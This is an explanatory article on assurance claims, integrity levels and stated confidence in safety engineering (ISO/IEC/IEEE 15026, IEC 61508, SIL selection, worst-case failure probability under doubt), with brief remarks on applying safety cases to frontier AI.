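# Integrity levels and assurance claims with stated uncertainty, from safety standards to AI systems

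## What assurance claims and integrity levels are

In engineering, assurance means having good grounds to believe that a system will do what someone has claimed it will do. Engineers need it most where a failure could kill people and they can't wait for accidents to show whether the claim is true, as with the electronics that shut down a chemical plant or the signalling on a railway. Safety standards for these systems require a developer to state a precise claim, support it with evidence, and reach a degree of confidence that rises with the harm a failure could do. Many standards express that confidence as a grade, called the integrity level. The practice developed around hardware and spread to software. More recently, researchers and auditors have tried to apply it to machine-learning components and to the most capable AI models.

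### Claims, arguments and evidence

The most general vocabulary for this work comes from standard 15026, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Its first part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore always applies to a particular claim rather than to a system in general.

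An assurance claim is a true-or-false statement that limits the values of a named property, under stated conditions and for a stated time, and limits how much uncertainty may remain. "The plant is safe" does not qualify because it names no property that anyone could check. A better claim would be that, over ten years of normal maintenance, the shutdown system fails to close the inlet valve on at most one in a thousand occasions when the reactor pressure passes 20 bar.

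Evidence is the data that bears on the claim, such as results from tests, inspections, simulations and audits. An argument connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the developer of the shutdown system has run 5,000 test shutdowns without a failure. That record supports the claim only if the tests resembled real emergencies and the installed unit matches the tested one, so the developer has to establish both points in the argument or state them as assumptions. An assurance case is the document that sets out the claim, argument and evidence so that an outsider can audit them. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case.

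The definition of an assurance case has become stricter. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2013), an earlier edition of the same Part 1, defined it as a reasoned, auditable document that supports the contention that the claim is satisfied. In the 2025 edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE require a "convincing and sound argument", using "sound" in the logical sense, which means that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. Under a strict reading, a document with one false premise is not an assurance case. No reviewer can be certain that every premise is true, so in practice reviewers judge whether the premises have enough support.

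Assurance also differs from improvement. If a developer runs another thousand tests and finds nothing wrong, the device is unchanged, but people have better reason to rely on it. ISO/IEC/IEEE consider such effort often worthwhile, even when the estimate of the property does not change. They also distinguish confidence that the specification meets real needs from confidence that the finished system meets the specification. For example, a controller can follow its specification exactly and still fail to meet real needs because the specification gives the wrong pressure limit.

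### The four parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026

Part 1 defines the vocabulary and concepts. Part 2 sets requirements for the structure of an assurance case. Part 3 covers how an authority defines a set of integrity levels, how a developer assigns them to a system and its elements, and how the developer meets each level's requirements. It does not prescribe a particular set of levels. Part 4 gives guidance on achieving a chosen claim, and on showing that the system achieves it, throughout the life cycle of a system or piece of software.

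Part 1 of the ISO/IEC/IEEE series gives no method for measuring any particular property. It also excludes the assurance of services that are operated and managed on an ongoing basis. That exclusion makes the vocabulary awkward to apply to today's AI models, which companies mostly offer as running services.

Parts 2 and 3 offer two ways to establish confidence in a system. In the 2011 edition of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, the choice between them depends on how well people understand the risks. An assurance case is the better choice where the risks or their treatment are new, or where suitable claims are unclear, and its author must justify the top-level claim itself. Where people understand the risks well, a separate organization can make the general argument once for many projects to reuse. Each project then picks a level from a known set and meets its requirements.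 An integrity level is in this respect an assurance case argued in advance, and its value depends on the quality of that argument.

For the same reason, integrity levels do not suit every field. Under the current Part 3, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), an authority may define them for an area only if "a substantial body of relevant experience" exists there and the people writing the definitions understand it well. Process plants and passenger cars have decades of such experience. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has a few years, during which its capabilities have changed greatly. Anyone who proposes integrity levels for frontier AI has to address this condition first.

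### Failure and tolerable risk

Part 1 defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform as required. Safety engineers mostly quantify failures using IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable electronic systems. Its fourth part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), contains two main measures, and which one applies depends on how the function operates.

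Some functions sit idle until something goes wrong. Engineers measure these by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the function fails dangerously when it is needed. If a plant needs its emergency shutdown once every two years and the pfd is 1 in 1,000, the shutdown will fail on average once in 2,000 years. Other functions, such as the control of a car's brakes, work continuously or nearly so. Counting separate demands on them makes little sense, so engineers use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

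For a single safety-related system, IEC also prohibits targets below a pfd of 10⁻⁵ (one failure in 100,000 demands) or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour (one in about 114,000 years of operation). It describes these as the limits of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve, and allows that simple designs may do better.

The 2010 edition is still the latest published edition. IEC's 2025 draft of a third edition, under the same title, adds definitions that cover artificial intelligence. Voting on the third edition of the standard's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC project data. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

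How low a failure probability must be depends on how much risk people will accept. The IEC defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so it may vary between societies and over time. Engineers cannot calculate it from the design of the plant, but once it is set, they can work backwards from it to determine what each protective measure must do.

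### Random and systematic failures

Whether a failure's probability can be estimated depends a good deal on its cause. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces ISO's 2013 definition, which says that nobody can predict with certainty whether a random failure will occur, but that its rate may be predictable, which allows calculation. For example, the spring that closes the inlet valve may weaken with age and snap. The maintenance crew cannot tell which valve will fail next, but they can use records from thousands of similar valves to estimate fairly well how many will fail in a year.

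A systematic failure, by contrast, occurs whenever particular conditions arise, and its cause lies in the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance. Suppose an error in the shutdown controller's program makes it miss any rise in pressure faster than 5 bar per second. Only changing the program removes the error. A second controller running the same program would miss the same rises, whereas a second valve does protect against a broken spring, because two springs seldom break on the same day.

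Chance still plays a part here, because nobody knows when a fast rise will come. If one emergency in 200 involves a fast rise, the programming error alone gives the shutdown system a pfd of 1 in 200. So we can meaningfully speak of the pfd of software. But it is hard to determine, because an engineer who knew enough about the error to calculate the pfd would correct the program instead.

The IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it still lets a developer claim that a safety function has reached its numerical target if the developer has met all the requirements in the standard. The IEC bases the requirements against systematic faults on industrial experience and judgement. The developer therefore infers that the function meets the target from having followed the rules, and that inference needs its own justification.

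In the current Part 3, ISO/IEC/IEEE list two ways a system can become dangerous besides random and systematic failures. Elements of the system can interact to cause a failure even though none of them is faulty, and failures can also arise from interactions between the system and its surroundings, including attacks.

### Failure probability and confidence

A pfd of 1 in 1,000 describes the shutdown system, while 90% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 1 in 1,000 describes what an assessor has reason to believe. Both are often written as probabilities, and people easily confuse them.

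Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the claim is true, and takes the pfd in that case to be exactly 1 in 1,000. The assessor sees a 10% chance that the design contains a serious error, which would make the system fail on one demand in ten. The assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand is then

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

or about 1 in 92. This is eleven times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Now let the developer make a more ambitious claim, a pfd of 1 in a million, while the doubt stays as it was. The result hardly moves: it is still about 1 in 100. But if a thorough review of the original design finds no error, and the assessor's confidence in the original claim rises to 99%, the probability of failure on the next demand falls to about 1 in 500, although nobody has touched the device.

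The sum requires the assessor to say how bad things would be if the claim were false, and often the assessor can't. Confidence also need not be expressed as a probability. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC's Part 1 uses "uncertainty" for any lack of certainty, whether or not it can be modeled with probabilities. It also says that the justified degree of confidence may vary between people or organizations. Converting an amount of uncertainty into a degree of confidence is, in its words, "not straightforward or well understood", so the decision maker still has to use judgment.

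A claim can also state both quantities, because it may include a limit on its own uncertainty. For example, "the pfd is no higher than 1 in 1,000, with at least 95% confidence" limits both how often the system fails and how much doubt remains.

### Two meanings of "integrity level"

The meaning of "integrity level" has changed, and the change involves the same two quantities. The original standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1998), used the term for the range of values of a property needed to keep the risk tolerable. The property was reliability for a protective function, and frequency of failure for an item whose failure could itself create the danger. This definition already fitted software badly. ISO/IEC wrote that software failures are "strictly systematic", so a software integrity level indicated the required degree of confidence that the software would work.

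In the 2011 edition of Part 3, ISO/IEC redefined an integrity level as a claim that includes limits on a property's values, a scope of applicability, and the allowable uncertainty about whether the system meets the claim. A name such as "level 3" is just a label for the claim. Separate integrity level requirements set out the activities and evidence that would show the claim is met. ISO/IEC repeated the definition in the 2013 edition of Part 1 and noted there that achieving an integrity level means the same as meeting its claim.

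The next edition of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2015), separated the integrity level from the claim. It defined an integrity level as the "required degree of confidence" that a system meets its integrity level claim. The claim was a requirement on a risk-reduction measure, and the risk was tolerable if the measure met it. The 2013 edition of Part 1 stayed in place until a new edition replaced it in 2019, so the series contained both the old and new definitions of an integrity level for more than three years.

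The 2023 edition of Part 3 omits the word "required" and defines the level as a "degree of confidence". The 2025 edition of Part 1 uses the same wording. This changes the meaning somewhat, because a required degree of confidence is a target that an authority can set before anyone has built the system. Without "required", the level could equally be the degree of confidence that the evidence so far supports.

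Nobody has settled what "integrity" means on its own. The 2011 edition already recorded the disagreement. In 2015 ISO/IEC called "integrity level" an indivisible label and declined to rely on any separate concept of integrity. The notes to the 2025 definition still record that the relevant communities have not agreed on a definition of "integrity" that fits its use in the phrase, so ISO/IEC/IEEE leave the word undefined.

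According to another of those notes, an integrity level is closely related to the likelihood that its claim is met, but different from it. ISO/IEC/IEEE do not explain the difference there. The likelihood is most naturally read as a probability, and the level as a grade on a scale that some authority has drawn up, with requirements attached to each grade. Two systems could then satisfy the requirements for the same level even if the claim were more likely to be true of one than of the other. The notes also acknowledge that confidence brings in something subjective, but their wording varies by edition. Integrity levels "can be" a subjective concept in the 2015 and 2025 editions, while the 2023 edition of Part 3 uses "is".

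IEC 61508 does not fit neatly into either scheme. ISO/IEC/IEEE's example of an integrity level claim under that standard is that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under all stated conditions, which includes no failure probability. Yet IEC link safety integrity levels (SILs) to numerical targets for dangerous failure. An engineer who reads a SIL as a limit on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) and an auditor who reads it as a degree of confidence can therefore both cite an international standard, and they will disagree about what a certificate means.

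## How to write a claim with limits, conditions and allowed doubt

An engineer and an auditor are less likely to disagree about a certificate if the claim behind it is complete. ISO/IEC/IEEE list seven things that a claim "potentially" contains: the property, the limits on its value, the duration, the conditions, and the uncertainty about whether the value meets the limits, about the duration and about the conditions. The writer has to decide which of these the claim needs. One way to decide is to start with a bad claim and ask what in it an assessor could not check.

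### From "safe" to a claim that someone can check

In the earlier example, a system closes a reactor's inlet valve when the pressure passes 20 bar. Its developer first writes "The shutdown system is safe", without specifying a property. One assessor examining safety might look for emergencies in which the valve stays open, while another might worry that the valve will slam shut for no reason and burst a pipe upstream.

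The developer claims that the shutdown system has a "low" probability of failure on demand (pfd). A demand is defined as the pressure passing 20 bar, and a failure as the valve not being fully closed three seconds later. The assessor can therefore classify every test as a success or a failure. But if 5,000 tests produce four failures, the assessor can't say whether the system has passed, because "low" has no numerical limit.

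The next version of the claim sets a limit: "The pfd is at most 5×10⁻⁴." That is one failure in 2,000 demands, a figure the developer takes from the plant's risk analysis. Four failures in 5,000 tests now seem to count against the claim, because that rate, 8×10⁻⁴, is above the limit. ISO/IEC/IEEE also allow a limit to be a single value or a range, to cover several dimensions at once, and to have boundaries that are not sharp.

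The claim is hard to check even with a number in it, because a pfd depends on the demands as well as the device. The earlier programming error, which makes the controller miss fast rises in pressure, gives a pfd of at least 1 in 200, ten times the limit, but a developer who tests only slow rises may find no failures. The claim therefore has to specify which demands it covers and the configuration, which here means the controller, the software version, the type of valve and the interval between maintenance tests.

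Developers can be tempted to use conditions to narrow a claim. A claim that excludes fast rises is much easier to support, but the plant will still have fast rises, so whoever accepts the claim needs some other protection against them. In the earlier edition of Part 1, ISO (2013) said the assurance case should cover every condition that could significantly harm the top-level claim or add to the uncertainty about it, but acknowledged that these conditions can be hard to identify at the start.

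The assessor also needs to know how long the claim lasts, since tests on a new valve are weak evidence about the same valve in its eighth year. "For five years" mostly answers this, but the developer should also say whether the limit applies throughout the period or only on average. If the pfd is 10⁻⁴ for four years and 2×10⁻³ in the fifth, the average of 4.8×10⁻⁴ meets the limit, but the pfd in the fifth year is four times the limit.

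What remains is the allowed doubt. No finite number of tests can prove that the pfd is below 5×10⁻⁴, so an assessor who doesn't know how much doubt is acceptable can't tell when the evidence is sufficient. One assessor might sign at 60% confidence and another only at 99.9%, and the two signatures would look the same. With the doubt included, the claim reads:

> In each of the five years after commissioning, the pfd of the shutdown system is at most 5×10⁻⁴, with 99% confidence, for the demands listed in the plant's hazard analysis and in the configuration listed in the installation record.

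### Doubt about the period and the conditions

This version states the five years and the list of demands as if they were certain. The developer may have chosen five years because the valve's seal usually lasts that long. But seals wear with use, and a plant that closes the valve every day in normal operation will reach 1,000 closures in under three years. The developer could state the probability that the seal wears out early, but it is simpler to write "five years or 1,000 closures, whichever comes first", because the operators can count closures.

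Doubt about a claim's conditions can lower the overall confidence in it. Suppose the assessor sees a 2% chance that the real demands will be harsher than those in the hazard analysis. If the 99% applies only when the demands match the analysis, the assessor's confidence that they match and that the pfd is within its limit is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%. A reader who thought the 99% covered everything would put the doubt at 1% when it could be nearly 3%. The assessor should state in the claim which doubts the percentage includes.

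Part 2 of the series gives short examples of several of the seven parts. A statement that a particular hazard has a probability below 10⁻³ in a year illustrates uncertainty about the conditions. The example of uncertainty about the value is less helpful. It describes software whose tests achieve 99% code coverage, with the supplier reviewing the remaining 1%. Code coverage is the share of the program that the tests have run, and a line can run in a test and still be wrong, so 99% coverage does not give 99% confidence in the software. A developer who copies this example may leave the uncertainty unstated without noticing.

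### What one per cent of doubt can cost

An assessor can't always say how badly the system would behave if the claim were false, as the earlier calculation with 90% confidence required. Suppose the assessor has confidence 1−a that the pfd is at most b, and knows nothing else. The worst case consistent with that belief is easy to construct. If the claim is true, the pfd can be no higher than b, so put it exactly there. If the claim is false, the pfd could be anything up to 1, so assume that the system fails on every demand. The expected pfd is then

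(1−a) × b + a × 1 = (1−a)b + a.

For the shutdown system this gives

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 = 0.010495,

or about 0.0105, some twenty times the limit in the claim. If the plant needs a shutdown once every two years, the expected number of missed shutdowns rises from one in 4,000 years to one in about 190. As before, nearly all of the figure comes from the doubt, so a stricter limit would hardly help.

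*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) derives this bound, and *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) extends it to systems with a record of successful operation. Both papers examine reasoning found in real safety cases. An engineer who needs a pfd of 10⁻³ collects evidence for 10⁻⁴, becomes fairly confident of it, and then treats 10⁻³ as certain. By the worst-case formula, this works only if the engineer is 99.91% confident in the stronger figure. A requirement of 10⁻⁵ would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence or be believed if they did.

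The 0.0105 is an average over what the assessor doesn't know, and it applies to one randomly chosen demand. Compounding it over many demands gives the wrong answer, because the serious defect is either present on every demand or on none. For 100 demands, the assessor's stated belief implies a chance of no failures of at least 0.99 × 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 94%, while compounding gives only 35%. Bishop and colleagues warn that a belief which is conservative for one measure is not generally conservative for another, so an assessor should redo the calculation for each.

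It is often unreasonable to assume that a system which misses its limit fails every time, because a single successful shutdown in realistic conditions rules that out. Bishop and colleagues took the example's figures, 99% confidence in a pfd of 5×10⁻⁴, and added 50 demands without a failure. The worst-case figure fell from 0.010495 to 0.000573. A system that usually fails would almost certainly have failed during those 50 demands. The worst remaining possibility is a pfd of about 1 in 50, and the successes make that less likely too. This reasoning holds only if the demands represent real use and someone recognises every failure. Fifty slow rises, for example, would not rule out a controller that misses all the fast ones. Supporting the limit itself also takes far more than 50 tests.

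An assessor can also relax the assumption without tests, by arguing that the claim could not be wrong by more than some factor. If the true pfd is at most 100 times the limit, the worst case becomes 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000995, or about twice the limit. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but consider it harder to defend. They also consider an assessor who thinks the system may have no faults. Before testing, that belief makes little difference. Even a 50% chance of perfection only reduces the original worst case from 0.0105 to 0.0102, because it lowers the pfd only in the case where the claim was already true.

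For an untested system, the harsh assumption is sometimes about right. If the specification gives the wrong pressure limit, for example, the valve could stay open in every emergency. Even thorough assessments have turned out to be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told a workshop that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare are "so often wrong", and that human wickedness was not the problem. In an earlier talk, Strigini (2023) proposed studying the history of such claims to learn how much to doubt new ones, depending on the kind of system and claim. That would give the value of *a* some basis in experience, where it otherwise rests on an expert's judgement.

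### A strong claim or a weaker one

The limit and the doubt both add to the risk, so a developer can choose whether to claim a looser limit or allow more doubt. Suppose an assessor would sign any one of four claims about the same system, and the plant's engineers know only the claim the assessor signs.

| Limit on the pfd | Confidence | Worst-case expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.1000 |
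| 1 in 2,000 | 99% | 0.0105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.0020 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 0.0101 |

The boldest claim gives by far the worst figure. The most cautious one does little better than the claim at 99%, because its limit is so loose. A limit of 1 in 1,000 does best because neither the limit nor the doubt is far larger than the other. If the assessor holds all four beliefs and reports them all, the worst case drops to about 0.00017, lower than for any of them alone. The single-belief figures are therefore high in large part because they use only one point of the assessor's opinion. But Bishop and colleagues point out that experts find it hard to give even one or two pairs of limit and doubt, and that they are very poor at judging extreme probabilities.

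The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s depended on a choice between a stronger claim and a weaker one that could be made with more confidence. According to Bishop and colleagues, the software-based primary protection system originally had to achieve a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ was enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ based on qualitative evidence, such as the quality of the production process and extensive analysis of the program. Realistic testing later supported that figure with high confidence.

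But nobody had written down how much confidence the decision required. Bishop and colleagues ask how confident the assessor was in the 10⁻³ figure, how confident the regulator needed to be, and whether "sufficiently confident" meant treating the figure as true. They found no clear answers. A British study group later discussed a new principle for safety figures, but nobody had adopted it by 2011. It would have stood alongside the existing rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and said that developers should be as confident in a safety figure as is reasonably practicable.

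Many assessors already make a similar adjustment by instinct, awarding one safety integrity level below the one they find evidence for. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to assess a described safety function. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2, which allows a pfd of up to 10⁻², yet their expected pfd was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1, because the small probability they gave to much higher failure rates raised the average. With so few participants, the experiment mainly illustrates this effect. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest lowering the claim by perhaps two levels where a safety argument rests mostly on compliance with a process and on expert judgement.

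A weaker claim is enough only if the plant can still meet its safety target with it. Sizewell B could, because it had a backup. If our chemical plant needs 5×10⁻⁴ and has no other protection, a well-supported claim of 10⁻² means the owner has to add some.

AI developers face a similar choice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the claim that a deployed system poses no cyber risk with a claim that sets an upper limit on the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage or number of deaths. The first claim is simple but very hard to believe. A developer may be able to hold the second with more confidence, but must then produce and defend the numbers.

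### Where the number goes

Barrett and colleagues note that a probability can appear inside the claim, outside it as a judgement on the argument, or in a standard that the developer has followed. It gives different information in each place, and a reader who confuses them can be badly misled.

The claim includes the limit of 5×10⁻⁴, so the argument has to support that figure, and a critic can attack it by showing, for example, that the tests contained too few fast rises. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a framework for assurance cases in which a developer can either include a number like this in the claim or make an absolute claim and estimate the confidence separately. According to Barrett and colleagues, the framework favours the first option when the aim is to make a strong case for a probability about the system.

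An outside number instead states how much confidence an assessor has in the argument for a claim. For example, the developer claims that the valve will close on every demand for five years, and the assessor judges that the argument deserves 95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been wrong one time in 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's method, and the forecast itself could contain a different probability. Outside numbers usually lack such a track record, because a forecaster learns the result every day, whereas the valve may face three real demands in five years.

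Researchers are still working out how to calculate confidence in a claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a method that gives each part of an argument separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its worked example, reducing the belief in one assumption reduced the confidence in the top-level claim. Developers can use the method to find the assumptions that most affect that confidence. The method does not show how badly the system would behave if the claim were false, which engineers also need to know.

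The third route is to show conformity with a standard and take the number from it. For a function that operates only on demand, SIL 3 in IEC 61508 corresponds to a pfd between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. A certificate for SIL 3 would not establish the claim in the example, because a system with a pfd of 9×10⁻⁴ also falls in that range. The certificate also would not determine the level of doubt. Bishop and colleagues found no guidance in IEC 61508 on how much evidence gives a particular confidence that a system belongs in its SIL. Bloomfield and colleagues, who looked at the 1998 edition, found that it requires 70% confidence for some hardware failure data but does not mention confidence in the part on software.

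The ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series has the opposite gap. It attaches a degree of confidence to conformity but no failure probability. Barrett and colleagues note that no comparable standard exists for frontier AI, which leaves developers to decide how much assurance is enough.

The 99% in the shutdown claim is also inside the claim, as the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition allows. This is slightly awkward because a claim has to be true or false, but justified confidence can vary between assessors, so "with 99% confidence" might be true for one and false for another. The developer can reduce the problem by naming the method, for example "99% confidence, calculated from the tests as the test plan describes". That figure then covers the doubt left by a limited number of tests, but not the chance that the tests were unrealistic or that someone overlooked a failure. Bishop and colleagues make the same distinction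 and find doubt about assumptions much harder to quantify. A careful assessor would report this second kind of doubt outside the claim, as a separate number or at least in words.

### The request for an uncertainty field

Companies need a common format to exchange assurance cases between software tools. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards consortium, publishes one called the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which defines the elements of an assurance case and how they connect. In May 2011, OMG logged a request from Samuel Redwine of MITRE, an American research organisation, for an "uncertainty" attribute on claims (OMG, 2011). Redwine called this the most important issue for compatibility with ISO/IEC 15026.

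The draft at the time already had "strength" and "confidence" fields, but they applied to the link between a piece of evidence and a claim. Redwine wanted the claim itself to include its uncertainty, and suggested several ways to record it: the probability that the claim is true, the rates of two types of statistical error, a standard deviation, or a word on a scale from "none" to "large".

OMG did not add the attribute, and in 2015 it deferred the request in version 1.1. OMG's *Uncertainty characteristic for claims* (2011) explains that the gap was real but the field had no common practice for recording confidence. A probability might have suited the most approaches, but users would have needed guidance on converting other measures into one. In 2017 OMG closed the request without change in version 2.0. It had concluded that not even a small group in industry had accepted an established approach,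 and it "deliberately pulled back" from standardising one.

The refusal to include a single numerical field for confidence is defensible, because some measures of confidence can't be converted into probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one that counts the specific doubts about an argument and how many of them the developer has resolved. If the developer has resolved seven of ten doubts, the result is 7|10. This doesn't mean a probability of 0.7, since the three remaining doubts might be trivial or fatal. Such a field would have encouraged people to compare figures that mean different things.

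Users can write "99% confidence" in the text of a claim, but there is no standard field from which another tool could read it. OMG suggested two workarounds. A user can attach a labelled value to any element, ideally with a vocabulary that a community has agreed on, or add a metaclaim, which is a claim about another claim. The metaclaim takes more work, but the developer can support it with its own argument and evidence, and a reviewer can dispute it.

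### When a claim stops applying

When the five years end, the developer stops claiming that the shutdown system's pfd is within the limit, but this does not show that the pfd is above it. The claim also stops applying if the plant changes the configuration or begins to produce demands that are not on the list. ISO/IEC/IEEE tell developers to maintain an assurance case whenever the design, environment or use of a system changes, because any of these changes can undermine the argument's assumptions.

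Small changes can do more damage than they seem to. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a result is correct. A team has checked its oracle extensively against the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. To weigh that evidence e for the claim c that the oracle is sound for the new version, they use the measure

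[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The oracle would have done well on the old version whether or not it can handle the changed requirements, so the two probabilities are equal and the measure is zero. Unless the team knows more about the change or the oracle, the evidence does not support the new claim. Similarly, after a software update, the old tests of the shutdown system do not support the claim until someone shows that the update did not change the shutdown function.

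Moving a device to a new location raises the same problem. Developers sometimes call a device "proven in use". *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) connects this label with claims about a system in a certain operational environment. Ten years of good performance in a plant with slow pressure rises would not by themselves justify the label in a plant with fast ones.

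The developer should write these endings into the claim as events that the operators can observe. The mix of demands shows why this takes some thought. With only two or three demands in five years, nobody can tell whether the share of fast rises is one in 200 or one in 20. The operators need to watch something that happens more often, such as pressure changes in normal running. If the hazard analysis covers rises of up to 10 bar per second, the claim could lapse when:

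- five years have passed since commissioning, or the valve has closed 1,000 times;
- anyone installs a part or a software version that is not in the installation record;
- the plant changes its feedstock, or the instruments record a rise faster than 10 bar per second;
- a maintenance test is more than a month overdue.

A failure in a real emergency should also suspend the claim. If the pfd is within its limit, the chance of at least one failure in three demands is at most 0.15%. A failure therefore gives the operator good reason to stop relying on the claim, although it does not prove the claim false.

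The claim should also name the person who decides what happens after it lapses. The reactor may still be running then, and the operator will have to stop it, add temporary protection, or accept the extra risk while an assessor reviews the evidence.

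## How the required level is set from the risk

In the shutdown claim, the developer took the limit of 5×10⁻⁴ on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) from the plant's risk analysis. The analysts start with the accident they want to prevent, decide how often people would tolerate it, and work back to how reliable the shutdown system must be. Engineers set integrity levels by the same reasoning, but more coarsely, sorting risks into a few grades. The grading method differs between process plants, cars and aircraft, and so does what a level specifies.

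### How an authority defines a set of levels

Part 3 of the 15026 series separates defining a set of levels from using it. Standards bodies and industry organisations usually define the levels, but the standard also allows a company department to do it. Those who define the levels don't have to be independent, but whoever later certifies that a system meets a level's requirements does.

The people defining the levels first have to decide whether their field is suitable. They need the substantial, well-understood experience that Part 3 demands and risks that they can clearly sort into high, medium and low. To set a level for the shutdown system, someone has to estimate from experience how often the pressure passes 20 bar and what happens if the valve then stays open. ISO/IEC (2015) advised an assurance case where such experience was missing, but the 2023 edition says only that assurance cases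 matter more when there is less experience. The weak point of this process is that the definers judge their own understanding.

If the field qualifies, the authority describes the class of systems and their environment. ISO/IEC/IEEE give the car standard, ISO 26262, as an example and describe its class as passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. That limit is out of date, because Part 9 of the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and the edition added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles. The boundary of the class matters because the experience comes from systems inside it. For example, a motorcyclist may not be able to handle a sudden swerve that an ordinary car driver could.

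The authority then describes the risk. It names what people want to protect, such as workers' lives, and the events that would harm it, such as a burst reactor. It also identifies the dangerous conditions and the circumstances that turn them into accidents. For example, a valve that can't close is dangerous, but the reactor bursts only if the pressure also passes 20 bar. The next step is to set the risk criteria, which include scales for severity and likelihood. The criteria have to fit the relevant laws and contracts, and the stakeholders usually agree on them. The authority can then say which risks are tolerable.

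It also has to state what other protection it assumes. The reactor may have a relief valve, and a contingency plan for the operators also counts. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that IEC 61508 assumes engineers can identify the safety-related system separately from everything else, while ISO 26262 treats the driver as part of the safety mechanism. Much of the difference between the two schemes follows from these assumptions.

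The authority writes the integrity level claim only at this point. For the shutdown system, the claim could be that the valve closes within three seconds whenever the pressure passes 20 bar. A higher risk requires more confidence in the claim, and therefore a higher level. Finally, the authority writes requirements for each level, justifies why they give enough confidence, and explains how a developer finds out which level applies.

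### From a tolerable accident frequency to a SIL

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two ranges of failure probability. The range for probability of failure on demand (pfd) applies to functions that act at most once a year, and the hourly range applies to those that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
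|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end. The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a continuous function at the upper end of SIL 3 fails dangerously about nine times in 10,000 years. A protective function at the upper end of SIL 3 that faces one demand a year fails about ten times in the same period.

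Now suppose the plant's records show that the pressure passes 20 bar about once in ten years, less often than in the earlier examples. The company and its regulator would tolerate one burst reactor in 20,000 years, or 5×10⁻⁵ a year. The reactor has no other protection, so every missed shutdown bursts it, and the accident frequency is the demand rate multiplied by the pfd. The highest acceptable pfd is therefore

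5×10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 5×10⁻⁴,

which falls in the range for SIL 3.

If demands came once in 30 years, a third as often, the same calculation would give a required pfd of 1.5×10⁻³, and the plant would need only SIL 2. A threefold error in the demand rate is enough to change the required level, although the accident would be just as bad. With this tolerable frequency, SIL 3 covers demand rates from about once in 20 years to once in two years. The rate of once in two years in the earlier examples gives a required pfd of 10⁻⁴, the strictest figure within SIL 3.

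A company can rarely estimate the rate that precisely. Suppose the estimate of once in ten years comes from three demands in 30 years of records. If demands occur at random at a steady rate, a 90% confidence interval runs from about once in 37 years to once in four years. The required pfd could then be anything from 1.8×10⁻³ to 1.9×10⁻⁴, so the records are compatible with both SIL 2 and SIL 3. They also don't show how often demands would occur with a new feedstock that makes the reaction less stable.

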